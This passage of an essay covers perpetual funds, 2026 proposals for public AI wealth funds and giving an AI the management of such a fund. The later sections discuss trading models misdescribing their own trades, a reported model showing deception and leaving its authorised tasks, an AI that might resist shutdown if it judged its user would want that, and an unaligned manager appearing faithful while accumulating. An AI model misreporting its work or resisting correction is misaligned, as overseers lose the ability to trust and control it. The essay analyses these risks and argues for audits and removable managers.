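In 1785 a French author mocked American optimism with a story about a man who left money to grow for 500 years. Benjamin Franklin liked the idea, and in 1790 he left £1,000 in trust to Boston and another £1,000 to Philadelphia. The trusts were to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and let the rest grow for another hundred years. He expected each fund to hold about £4 million by 1990, or some $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

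In fact the two funds together held only about $7.3 million. Hanson calculates in *Parable of the Multiplier Hole* that Boston's grew by 2.2% a year after inflation and Philadelphia's by 1.8%. Those figures leave out the money the cities withdrew halfway. If each withdrew about three quarters of its fund, as Franklin planned, the returns were closer to 2.9% and 2.5%. Incomes per person in America grew by a little under 2% a year over the same period, so waiting may have been barely worthwhile by Trammell's test. But the economy as a whole grew by more than 3.5% a year, much faster than the funds.

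Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron, died in 1919 and left most of his fortune in a trust that would end 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime, about as long as the rule against perpetuities allowed. That grandchild died in 1989, and twelve descendants shared the money in 2011. Branwen estimates that the trust shrank from about $400 million to about $100 million in constant prices, although it lost little to payouts and legal defeats. That is a loss of about 1.5% a year during one of the best centuries for investors in history. If the trust had earned 5% a year after inflation, it would have ended up more than 300 times as large.

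Franklin's funds and Burt's trust disappointed because their returns were poor, as did Thellusson's trust. Nobody seized the money, and the trustees of Franklin's funds and Burt's trust mostly waited as instructed. Franklin's loans suited a city of small workshops, but borrowers became hard to find as industry changed. A modern founder could avoid much of this by telling trustees to hold a low-fee, diversified share fund, although nobody has yet tested that for a century.

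Plans to accumulate for longer have run into trouble sooner. Starting in 1936, the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen put $2.8 million into trusts that were to accumulate for 500 or 1,000 years for the benefit of a church, a college and the state of Pennsylvania. In 1977, according to *Let Us Give To Future*, an economist testified in court that the trusts would eventually "absolutely own the world". At 4% a year, $2.8 million would grow to about $900 trillion in 500 years. The trusts were still small, but the forecast alone led courts to end the accumulation. The courts let the trusts survive but made them pay out their income every year.

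### When waiting beats spending

In Trammell's 279-year example, waiting gains about 2.3% a year before accounting for the risk of loss. A 0.5% yearly risk lengthens the wait to about 356 years before a foundation can do more good than by helping the poorest today. At the 1.6% found in Bursa, the wait is nearly 1,000 years, and at Branwen's 4.5%, waiting never does more good. The decision therefore depends mostly on whether the yearly risk of loss is above or below 2.3%, and the best available evidence includes estimates both above and below it.

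Waiting is most attractive to donors whose cause already has plenty of impatient funders, who see no unusually good opportunity now, and who can keep the money safe and well invested. It is a poor choice for donors who expect a decisive problem in the next few decades, because money still invested when the problem arrives will not have helped to address it. Founders who want only a larger share of total wealth have to compare their returns with the growth of that wealth, which is usually harder to beat than the rise in the cost of helping people.

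A private foundation in the United States is the wrong vehicle for accumulating money over a long period, because it has to pay out nearly 5% a year and would earn only 4.4% in Trammell's example. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that the minimum would matter little if full automation made returns much higher. Trammell suggested in the interview that charitable trusts are exempt from the rule, but American tax law treats many of them as private foundations. Donor-advised funds are exempt for now, and he proposed that patient donors keep many separate funds instead of one conspicuous fortune. That would spread the risk of theft or bad management but offer little protection against a law that applied to all of the funds.

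The promises to let money accumulate that people have kept lasted one or two centuries and had a definite end. Anna Mott, a campaigner for women's votes, left $1,000 to grow for a hundred years, and the city of Toledo, Ohio, received $215,000 in 2002. An end date gives somebody a reason to look after the money until then. Nobody has that reason when a fund is supposed to accumulate forever, and its trustees must explain to each generation why that generation should not be the one to benefit.

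## Supplying the principal: proposals for public AI wealth funds

A spending rule only helps people who have principal to protect. Norway and Alaska had oil, universities have donors, and foundations usually have a rich founder. But many people own little or no capital, so a fund in their name needs another source of wealth. If AI takes over most paid work, they will also lose the wages they might have saved. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed filling such a fund with shares in AI companies.

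### Income, a state fund or shares of one's own

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing wealth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. They set aside how the state raises the money and rank the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces that wealth.

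Universal basic income gives citizens very little control over companies. The government sends everyone cash, and citizens influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens somewhat more control, because the state also votes as a shareholder and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, the government gives people shares of their own, in an index fund or in AI companies, so they can vote and collect dividends without relying on the state to act for them. Trammell and Ho also imagine giving each citizen a switch that shuts down particular machines, so that people could withhold capital as strikers withhold labour, though they admit that this sounds cartoonish.

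The ranking is approximate, because a democratic state that actively votes a large block of shares might give its citizens more influence than millions of separate shareholders would have.

Control matters if people can't count on the state to keep paying them once their labour has little value. Trammell and Ho take this worry seriously, but point out that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour is not considered very valuable. They also ask why the state should provide capital at all, since a basic income would let people with different needs choose for themselves whether to buy shares.

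They give three reasons the state might step in anyway. People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. If a few owners hold most of the capital, they may gain political power over everyone else, so widespread ownership protects other people as well as the owners. A large fund may also invest more cheaply, buy into private companies that small investors can't reach, and vote its shares as a block. Only this last reason clearly favours a state fund over individual shares. The state could deal with poor saving by giving people shares and limiting how fast they can spend them.

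### OpenAI's fund and the talks with Trump

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper on 6 April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. Every citizen would have a stake in the fund. According to corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, AI companies would supply part of the money, and national managers would invest it in long-term assets, including AI companies and other businesses.

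OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". American Action Forum's *AI*, a think tank's critique of public stakes, points out that Congress would have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, decide what the fund could buy and sell, and determine how to use the proceeds.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join. If the fund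 held only OpenAI's 5% stake and paid out 5% of its value annually, each of about 340 million Americans would receive roughly $6 a year.

In June, President Trump described his own version as a "partnership" in which companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public and send people dividends, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. Participation would be voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the public had seen no details by July, so it is unclear who would vote the shares or how much people would receive. The idea was still under discussion on 1 November, when Kyrylenko (2026) criticised it for concentrating power in Washington in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*.

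The administration's existing shareholdings are a poor model for a perpetual fund. It has made 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including one with the chipmaker Intel. Schena (2026) writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that the income goes back to the government without any set use. Federal budget rules also treat a share purchase as spending and provide very little means of recording the returns, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). This makes it hard for the government to commit to reinvesting those returns.

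### Senator Sanders's half share

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. They would pay the tax in shares, which would leave the public owning half of each company. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days.

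The companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep all their shares, but those shares would then make up half the company.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but companies would owe it again whenever they issued more shares, including shares for employees. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, raises another $10 billion from private investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half has risen from $50 billion to $55 billion. The fund invested nothing, so its gain comes at the expense of the earlier private owners. This would make it costly for AI companies to raise money by selling shares, which many of them need to do.

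Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commissioners would choose as many of each company's directors as the fund's votes allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits.

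Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. But Congress would have to approve the spending and could choose services over cheques, as Alaska's legislators often have.

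The source of the cash is also unclear. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mostly from dividends. Chipmakers could pay some of it, but OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The commissioners could use their votes to demand bigger dividends, which would leave the companies less to invest. Otherwise, the first payments would probably fall well short of $1,000.

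### After the November elections

In a June survey cited by Schena, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half the companies' stock. But in August the bill still had only one sponsor in Congress and had seen no action since it went to the Senate Finance Committee in June, according to BillTrack50's legislative tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

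Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill. It would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. A smaller, voluntary fund would also need Congress to act, but it seems more likely to become law during Trump's term.

### Objections and answers

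David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto adviser, called public stakes "nationalization" and warned that they would speed up a fusion of companies and government. That is a fair description of Sanders's bill, which would give the state half the votes and let its directors put public goals ahead of profit, but it fits a 5% stake much less well. A fund meant only to build wealth could also accept non-voting shares, but it would then lose much of the control that puts it above basic income in Trammell and Ho's ranking. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) replies that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership.

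Some critics accept sovereign wealth funds but object to this source of money. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from books, code, art and research by millions of people. That supports paying the public something, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

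The government would also regulate the companies it partly owned. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, warns that it might hesitate to enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help that company grow.

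Sanders's bill deals with part of this problem. Commissioners couldn't own shares in the AI companies or join them within five years of leaving, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. The directors they chose could support safety measures that cost the company money. But Congress would still both write AI laws and decide how to spend the fund's payouts. A safety law that halved the value of AI shares would halve the sum available for voters, and the rules for commissioners wouldn't remove Congress's incentive to avoid such a law.

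The American Action Forum adds that competing companies would all have directors pursuing the same government goals, which could weaken competition. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

A fund that owned only AI shares would also depend heavily on one industry. The Congressional Research Service compares today's AI spending with the canal and railway booms of the nineteenth century, when transformative technologies attracted too much investment and prices later fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value. It is therefore misleading for Sanders's staff to say that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. If the value of the fund's shares fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion and stayed there, the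 possible payment would fall from about $1,000 to $500. Because the payout would depend on an average over only twelve months, people would feel most of the loss within about a year.

The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. The bill also doesn't require the commissioners to diversify. OpenAI's proposed mix of assets would be safer, but perhaps less safe than it sounds, because a few large technology companies with major AI businesses already make up more than 40% of the S&P 500 index of American shares.

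Concentrating the fund in AI shares has one advantage for people who fear losing their jobs to AI: the shares may be worth most if AI replaces many workers, so the fund would pay well when its beneficiaries needed it. They would still be at risk if AI displaced workers but competition kept the companies' profits low.

A voluntary fund would avoid the constitutional challenge, but it would be only as large as companies allowed. If every company covered by Sanders's estimate gave 5% instead of 50%, the fund would hold about $700 billion, and a 5% payout would provide around $100 a person. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that in return for contributing, AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* warns that a voluntary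 scheme could co-opt the campaign for a compulsory one.

A gift made from mixed motives can still do good. Many waqf founders gave away part of their wealth to protect the rest, and their gifts still provided soup kitchens for the poor. However, a donated stake would shrink if the company later issued more shares. If OpenAI gave away 5% and then increased its share count by a fifth, the public would own about 4.2%.

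### Does any of the return stay invested?

Most of the publicity has been about how much of each company the public would own and how large a cheque people would get, but whether the fund lasts depends more on how much of its return it keeps.

Suppose the fund's shares return a constant 8% a year after inflation, counting dividends and share price gains. The fund starts with 100 units and makes a payout at the end of each year. The table compares paying out the whole return, paying out 3% and reinvesting the other 5%, and paying out 5%, as in Sanders's bill.

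| Payout rate | First payout | Total paid over 30 years | Fund after 30 years | Payout in year 31 | Size relative to an owner who reinvests everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 240 | 100 | 8 | 10% |
| 5% | 5 | 238 | 243 | 12.1 | 24% |
| 3% | 3 | 199 | 432 | 13.0 | 43% |

The fund that pays out 3% gives people less each year than the 8% fund until year 22, and its total payments don't catch up until year 37. But after thirty years it is more than four times as large as the 8% fund. If the funds start with $7 trillion and the population doesn't change, the 8% fund pays each American about $1,650 every year, while the 3% fund pays about $620 in the first year and roughly $2,670 in year 31. The larger first payment would be much easier to campaign on.

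Sanders's 5% payout is a reasonable compromise in this example. Over thirty years it pays out almost as much as spending the entire return, and the fund still more than doubles. But the example assumes a generous 8% return. At the 4% real return that Norway's fund has averaged, a 5% payout would reduce the principal by about 1% a year. Even at 8%, the fund would fall further and further behind an investor who reinvests more of the return.

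The bill also protects the fund's ownership share in a way that has little to do with the payout. An ordinary shareholder who spends every dividend owns a smaller fraction of a company each time it sells new shares to other people. The public fund would receive as many new shares as the company sold, for free, so it could spend all its dividends and still own half of every taxed company. It would also acquire half of each new AI company that grew large enough to owe the tax. As long as Congress kept the tax, the fund would get much of the benefit of reinvesting in the American AI industry without having to reinvest its dividends. Private owners could still gain on the fund by reinvesting their dividends elsewhere.

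Trump's suggestion of sending people the companies' dividends could also keep much of the wealth invested. If a company earned an 8% return for its shareholders, paid out 3% as dividends and reinvested the rest, the public's holding would grow at 5% without any spending rule. The company's board would in effect set the payout rate. This would work only if the government didn't sell the shares or press the board for larger dividends when it needed money.

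### Limits on selling an individual stake

Under universal basic capital, each person owns the shares, so there are no trustees for a spending rule to restrain. Trammell and Ho note that the government might instead limit people's right to sell. If shares worth 100 units pay a 3% dividend and grow in value by 5% a year, an owner who spends the dividends but never sells will have shares worth 432 units after thirty years. An owner who sells on the first day gets 100 units to spend, and the later growth goes to the buyer.

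Letting citizens sell their shares could reduce the human share of wealth, because the most eager buyers are likely to be the most patient owners. If AI systems can own shares, a programme that gives every citizen a stake could end with AI systems owning much of what was given out. A government could reduce this risk by allowing sales only to other citizens or to a public fund.

A ban on selling shares isn't enough if people can borrow against them. An owner could take out a large loan, spend the money, and use dividends to repay the lender for decades. Trammell and Ho suggest limiting borrowing against future basic income payments, much as the United States restricts borrowing against Social Security, its public pension. The same restriction would make sense for shares.

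A complete ban on sales could trap people in a failing company. The waqf's history suggests protecting the value of the principal while leaving the manager free to change the investments. The government could let people swap investments inside a protected account and limit only what they take out. If they could withdraw 3% of the account each year, and it automatically reinvested the rest, it would grow exactly like the fund that pays out 3%.

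Any such limit will be hardest on people who need money immediately. The Next Web reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is exploring compulsory grants of shares to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Someone who has just lost a job has a good reason to sell, and 3% of a small holding won't pay the rent. A separate cash benefit would let the government keep the limit without leaving that person destitute.

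Individual stakes also need a new source of capital for each generation. A fund that pays everyone alive can include a newborn by dividing the next payout among one more person. If citizens own the shares themselves, the government has to find a new stake for each child or recover some shares when their owners die. Leaving everything to heirs would give some children several stakes and others none.

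## Giving an AI the management of the fund

Whatever the source of a fund's capital, an AI could manage it by choosing the investments, calculating each year's payout under the spending rule, and refusing requests for more than the rule allows.

An AI that invested better than the fund's current managers would raise its return, but this would help the fund keep its share of wealth only if other owners didn't get the same help. An AI would add little by calculating the payout, which can be as simple as multiplying the fund's value by 3%. It would be more useful for spotting spending disguised as investment, as when a university asks its endowment for a loan at almost no interress, or a trustee has the fund buy a cousin's house at twice its value. An AI would help a patient fund most by refusing requests to spend sooner, which beneficiaries, trustees and legislators all have reasons to make.

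### What Norway's oil fund does with AI

Norges Bank Investment Management, the branch of Norway's central bank that runs the oil fund, uses AI heavily but keeps people in charge of investment decisions. *Strategy 28*, its plan for 2026 to 2028, describes the organisation as "all-in on AI" but adds that technology will "augment our judgment, not replace it". The organisation aims to halve manual work and set up "digital colleagues" for routine tasks.

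About half of the fund's roughly 700 employees write their own tools with Anthropic's Claude, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). They use these tools mostly to gather information, for instance to monitor the 7,000 companies the fund owns shares in or to rehearse a contract negotiation. Stian Kirkeberg, who heads the fund's AI work, expects that AI agents will eventually make limited decisions while people watch. The fund doesn't allow this yet because the tools still make errors.

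Since 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management has used language models to search for public information about every company on its first day in the fund's share portfolio. Within 24 hours, the models flag possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud. The manager says that its staff always review the findings before acting, and that it has sold its shares in several flagged companies before the rest of the market reacted. Any effect on the fund's return is too small to see. All its sales of risky companies, including those made without AI, lowered the return on its shares by 0.04 percentage points in 2025, but have added about 0.01 points a year since 2012.

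The fund also cut its trading costs by about 30% between 2023 and 2025. Norges Bank Investment Management puts the saving at 5.8 billion kroner, while Tangen told parliament it was 4.8 billion. Either figure is roughly 0.01% of the fund a year, and AI was only one of several causes of the saving. Over the same three years the fund trailed its benchmark by 0.31 percentage points a year, mainly because of its real estate. Employees say AI has made them over 20% more productive, but that gain is not yet clear in the fund's returns. A smaller fund that pays high fees might gain more from AI.

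### Tests of AI systems as investors

The most careful recent test gives little reason to expect higher returns. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gave six models a simulated $100,000 each to invest in 56 large American companies. The models made decisions every fifth trading day through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. They saw each headline only after it was published. In many runs Wang also disguised the companies and dates so that the models could rely less on what they remembered.

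Wang then separated the return that came from holding the market, or from favouring certain types of share, from the return that came from picking individual companies, which investors call alpha. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The models' trades did about as well as trades in random companies from the same sector.

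Luck also made a large difference. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. This is a reason to give less weight to short contests such as HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, in which six weeks of live trading produced results ranging from a gain of nearly 10% to a loss of 15.1%.

The models' behaviour in the 2020 crash should worry a founder more than their lack of alpha. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Norway's fund, by contrast, has a standing instruction to buy more shares when they fall far enough below 70% of the portfolio.

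Wang tested small and mid-size models, and stronger ones may do better. In a trading game run by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2026), Claude and ChatGPT guessed which way markets would move about as well as five expert traders, including the founder of a large hedge fund. But few professionals beat the market for long.

Wang's most useful result for a perpetual fund is about following written rules. When GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, was instructed to hold at least 30% cash if markets looked uncertain or hostile, its share of money in stocks was lower in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. An AI that reliable could probably apply a spending rule. But nobody in the test pleaded with the model to make an exception, so we learn little about whether it would refuse a beneficiary.

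An AI can also invest profitably while reporting poorly on what it is doing. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) let 13 models trade ten Chinese shares in simulated accounts from March to June 2026, with three decisions a day. Returns ranged from −3.6% to 10.8%, compared with 1.7% for buying and holding all ten shares. The researchers then checked each model's reports against its orders, its account and the information it had at the time.

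At 73% of the points where a model traded, there was at least one fault or something that couldn't be verified. Most of the problems concerned how models used evidence, such as citing a company's growing revenue while ignoring large losses in the same document. Qwen3 235B misdescribed its own trades at a quarter of its trading points. Trustees who looked only at returns would have missed these problems. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, earned the highest return and still had a problem at 68% of its trading points.

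### Committing to a payout that people can't raise

The case for letting an AI refuse requests for money is that people have been bad at refusing them. Trustees who sincerely plan to spend a modest fixed sum may still raise it every time the fund grows. An AI could keep to the original sum for a century because it wouldn't face an election, want money for a new laboratory, or have to hand over to successors who cared less about the founder's plan.

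How firmly an AI manager binds the trustees and beneficiaries depends on who controls it. Suppose a bank releases the fund's money only with the AI's approval. If the trustees can retrain the AI or replace it with a more compliant one, beneficiaries who want more money will lobby the trustees, much as they would without the AI. In that case, the AI adds a delay and perhaps some embarrassment. If nobody can retrain or replace it, the principal is safe from the beneficiaries, but nobody can correct the fund's policy either.

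An AI that nobody could overrule could ruin the fund by following a fixed payout rule after conditions change. Suppose a founder orders a 3% payout when investments earn 4% after inflation, and the return later falls to 1%. The fund would then shrink by 2% a year, and after fifty years it would have about 36% of its original purchasing power. A fixed payout may also be too low for an emergency. With a strict 3% limit, such an AI would have refused Norway's extra spending during the pandemic.

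When the terms of waqfs became outdated, their managers at least found loopholes, but a perfectly obedient AI would close those loopholes. If thousands of founders used the same model and standard terms, one drafting mistake could also damage all their funds at once.

I think this danger is at least as serious as overspending, because a founder today knows so little about the economy the fund will operate in. A good commitment would make raising the payout slow and difficult, but still possible.

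### A beneficiary who asks for the principal

Suppose a fund of 100 units earns 5% a year and pays 3% a year to its only living beneficiary, who asks the AI manager for all 100 units. Agreeing would end the fund, while refusing would leave it with about 269 units in fifty years, paying out about 8 a year, perhaps to her grandchildren.

Wei Dai, commenting on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, saw a general "fundamental tension" between an AI's deference to people and its long-term success. An AI that respects people's short-term wishes will respect them even when they are mistaken. It will therefore do worse over the long run than an AI that pursues a goal without deferring to anyone, especially if unaligned AIs are ready to exploit the mistakes. People may also fail to understand a complicated strategy well enough to ask for it.

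Christiano replied that he meant wishes something like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", rather than ones as narrow as "Start a car company". An AI with that broader instruction could gather resources as patiently as any rival, and its user would decide later what to do with them. Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow wishes when arguing that such an AI was safe, and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that he meant the wishes people would have on reflection. A user often can't tell whether they are still in control, so the AI has to go by more than the user's current opinion.

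His reply works well for choosing investments, because the beneficiary can want the portfolio to grow, and want the final say over it, without understanding it. But it gives no clear answer when she asks for the 100 units, because the AI must then choose between refusing, which makes her money, and paying, which leaves her in control.

The AI could try to predict what its user would want on reflection, and refuse a withdrawal it expected her to regret. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI that reasons this way might also resist being switched off, if it judged that its user would on reflection prefer it to keep running.

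When a beneficiary asks a perpetual fund for some of its principal, the AI managing it can follow the founder's written terms instead of guessing whether she would regret taking the money. The founder also meant the principal for people who come later, and set limits on how much she can have. If she asks for more, the AI can refuse because of those terms, which she and a court can read, and then tell her how to apply for a change. It doesn't need general permission to overrule people for their own good. This is less satisfying if the terms are bad, or if she needs the money for an operation, so the terms should provide for hardship.

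A fund that pays on demand is also exposed to a failure on Christiano's list. If an AI does whatever one person wants, an opponent can redirect it just by changing what that person wants. A beneficiary who can withdraw the whole fund in an afternoon is an obvious target for a fraudster, or for a persuasive AI trying to buy the assets cheaply. Delaying the withdrawal gives other people time to notice the manipulation.

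### If the manager is unaligned

All of this assumes that the AI is aligned. An unaligned manager would itself be one of the patient accumulators that the fund is meant to protect people from. It would have its own reasons to reinvest the returns and refuse requests for the principal, so while the fund was growing it might look exactly like a faithful manager.

The losses could be very large. The unaligned AI in Christiano's example starts with 1% of the world's resources. If it also managed funds holding half of all human wealth, it would immediately control just over 50% of those resources, a share that would take far longer to reach through patient saving alone. Christiano told Wei Dai that he was particularly worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

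Developers can't yet rule out that an AI fund manager might exceed its investment limits and then misreport what it had done. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

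OpenAI caught the problem before release, which is somewhat reassuring. But most trustees couldn't run such tests, so they would have to trust the developer's results. Until the tests are much better, it seems reasonable to let an AI invest within tight limits and calculate a payout that anyone can check. It should not have sole power to withhold the principal.

### Who is the trustee, and who answers for losses

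An AI can't be a trustee under present law. A trustee must be able to hold property, and a court must be able to order the trustee to repay it, so only a human or an organisation with legal personality, such as a company, can be one. No major legal system treats an AI as a legal person, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI could in effect control an American company with no human members. Even if courts accepted that, a company usually needs a licence to offer trustee services.

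An AI can work for a trustee. In England, the Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees hire an agent to invest, provided they give the agent a written policy and keep the arrangement under review. Trustees of a private trust can't delegate decisions about whether or how to distribute its assets, but an AI could calculate payouts using a formula the founder had set.

Beneficiaries bear the many losses that are nobody's fault, such as a fall in share prices when the trustees have invested sensibly. If the manager was careless, the trustees' liability depends on how they hired it. Most American states follow a model statute under which trustees who take reasonable care in choosing, instructing and reviewing an agent are not liable for the agent's mistakes. The agent owes the trust its own duty of care. These rules fit a company that sells AI management as a service, though its contract may limit what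 it has to pay.

Trustees who run the AI themselves have no agent who can be held responsible for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but they would probably hold trustees responsible for their AI in the same way. Courts have rarely had to decide how closely a prudent trustee must check an AI's work.

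The law also limits how far any manager can refuse to pay out the principal. Under the English rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), beneficiaries who are all adults and together own the whole fund can end the trust and take the principal, whatever the founder wanted. American courts usually won't allow this if it would defeat an important purpose of the trust. Unborn beneficiaries can't consent, which gives a perpetual family trust some protection, but an English court can agree to changes on their behalf. If an AI still refused to comply after such a ruling, its trustees would be in contempt of court.

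### A model mandate

A founder could give an AI manager the following terms. They assume that human trustees oversee the fund and that a separate bank, the custodian, holds the assets and makes the payments.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Objective | The manager shall seek the highest real return after costs on behalf of the beneficiaries. It shall hold 70% global shares and 30% bonds, restore that mix after large market moves, and keep expected relative volatility below 0.5 percentage points. |
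| Payout limit | The custodian shall pay out 3% of the fund's average value over three years, or a lower rate equal to the expected real return minus economic growth. An outside panel shall make both estimates. If the panel and the trustees declare an emergency, the rate may rise by 2 percentage points for up to two years. |
| Amendment | The trustees may update the purpose or lower the payout limit by a single vote. Raising the limit takes two votes, five years apart. The manager has no vote and no veto. |
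| Outside audit | Every quarter, an auditor with no ties to the manager or its developer shall compare the manager's reports with the custodian's records. The auditor shall also test the manager with improper requests. |
| Replacement | The trustees may dismiss the manager at any time without its agreement. The assets stay with the custodian, and the payout limit applies under every successor. |

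The objective names the beneficiaries because an AI that aimed only to enlarge the fund would have a reason to resist every payout. The investment limits resemble Norway's. Expected relative volatility measures how far a fund's return is likely to stray from its benchmark in normal markets. Norway's finance ministry allows its fund 1.25 percentage points, and the actual figure was 0.37 at the end of 2025. Since Wang's models showed no skill at picking shares, a tight limit probably sacrifices little return. The fixed mix also makes the manager buy shares after a crash instead of selling them.

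The payout limit falls when returns do, so the fund wouldn't keep spending 3% if returns fell to 1%. The panel makes the estimates because a manager could otherwise change the payout by changing its forecast. Two emergency years at 5% would cost about 4% of the fund, which is better than having people abandon the limit in the next crisis. A founder who wanted the fund to keep pace with owners who reinvest everything would have to set the limit far lower.

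Under the amendment clause, a payout that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. If it is too low for five years, people go without some spending but the money is still in the fund, whereas any excess paid out is gone. The delay also gives people time to uncover a fraud or recognize a passing enthusiasm. Without it, trustees could change the payout as quickly as Norway changed its fund's ethical guidelines.

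The audit is needed because good returns can hide bad records, as they did in the test by Liu and colleagues. Norges Bank Investment Management already asks the companies it invests in to have their AI systems independently verified and regularly audited. AI could do much of the auditing cheaply. When Liu and colleagues had two OpenAI models repeat their human experts' judgements, the models agreed with the experts 92% and 94% of the time. The auditor should use an AI from a different developer than the manager's, so that the two are less likely to share a fault.

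The replacement clause lets the trustees remove a faulty or unaligned AI without gaining access to the principal, because the custodian would enforce the same limit under the next manager. The AI can warn the custodian about a disguised payout, but it can't block anyone's access. The trustees must also be willing to use the clause, and close ties to a supplier can make them reluctant. In April 2026 Norway's fund admitted that it should have refused when Anthropic asked its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, to praise Claude in the company's marketing. *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame* (Nordseth, 2026) cites a law professor's warning that the endorsement could disqualify the fund in later purchases of AI services. A founder can make dismissal easier by paying a second supplier to keep a replacement ready.

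## Checking whether human funds would keep pace with patient AI owners

A fund run on those terms could still pay out 3% of its value every year, while an AI owner with no beneficiaries might pay out nothing. Even if both earned the same return, the AI's wealth would grow faster than the fund's. How much this matters depends on how long a large human lead would last.

### A test in four parts

Four differences determine how fast an AI owner gains on a human fund:

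1. Payout: the share of its wealth that the fund spends each year, minus the share the AI spends.
2. Return: how much less the fund earns on the same kinds of investment, because of fees, bad advice or lack of access.
3. Investment risk: the growth the fund loses, compared with the AI, by taking too much risk or too little.
4. Yearly loss risk: the fund's chance of being lost in a given year, minus the AI's.

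The four add up to the gap, which is the rate at which the fund shrinks relative to the AI's wealth. The time a lead lasts is the natural logarithm of the ratio of human to AI wealth, divided by the gap. If humans own 99 times as much as the AI, that logarithm is about 4.6.

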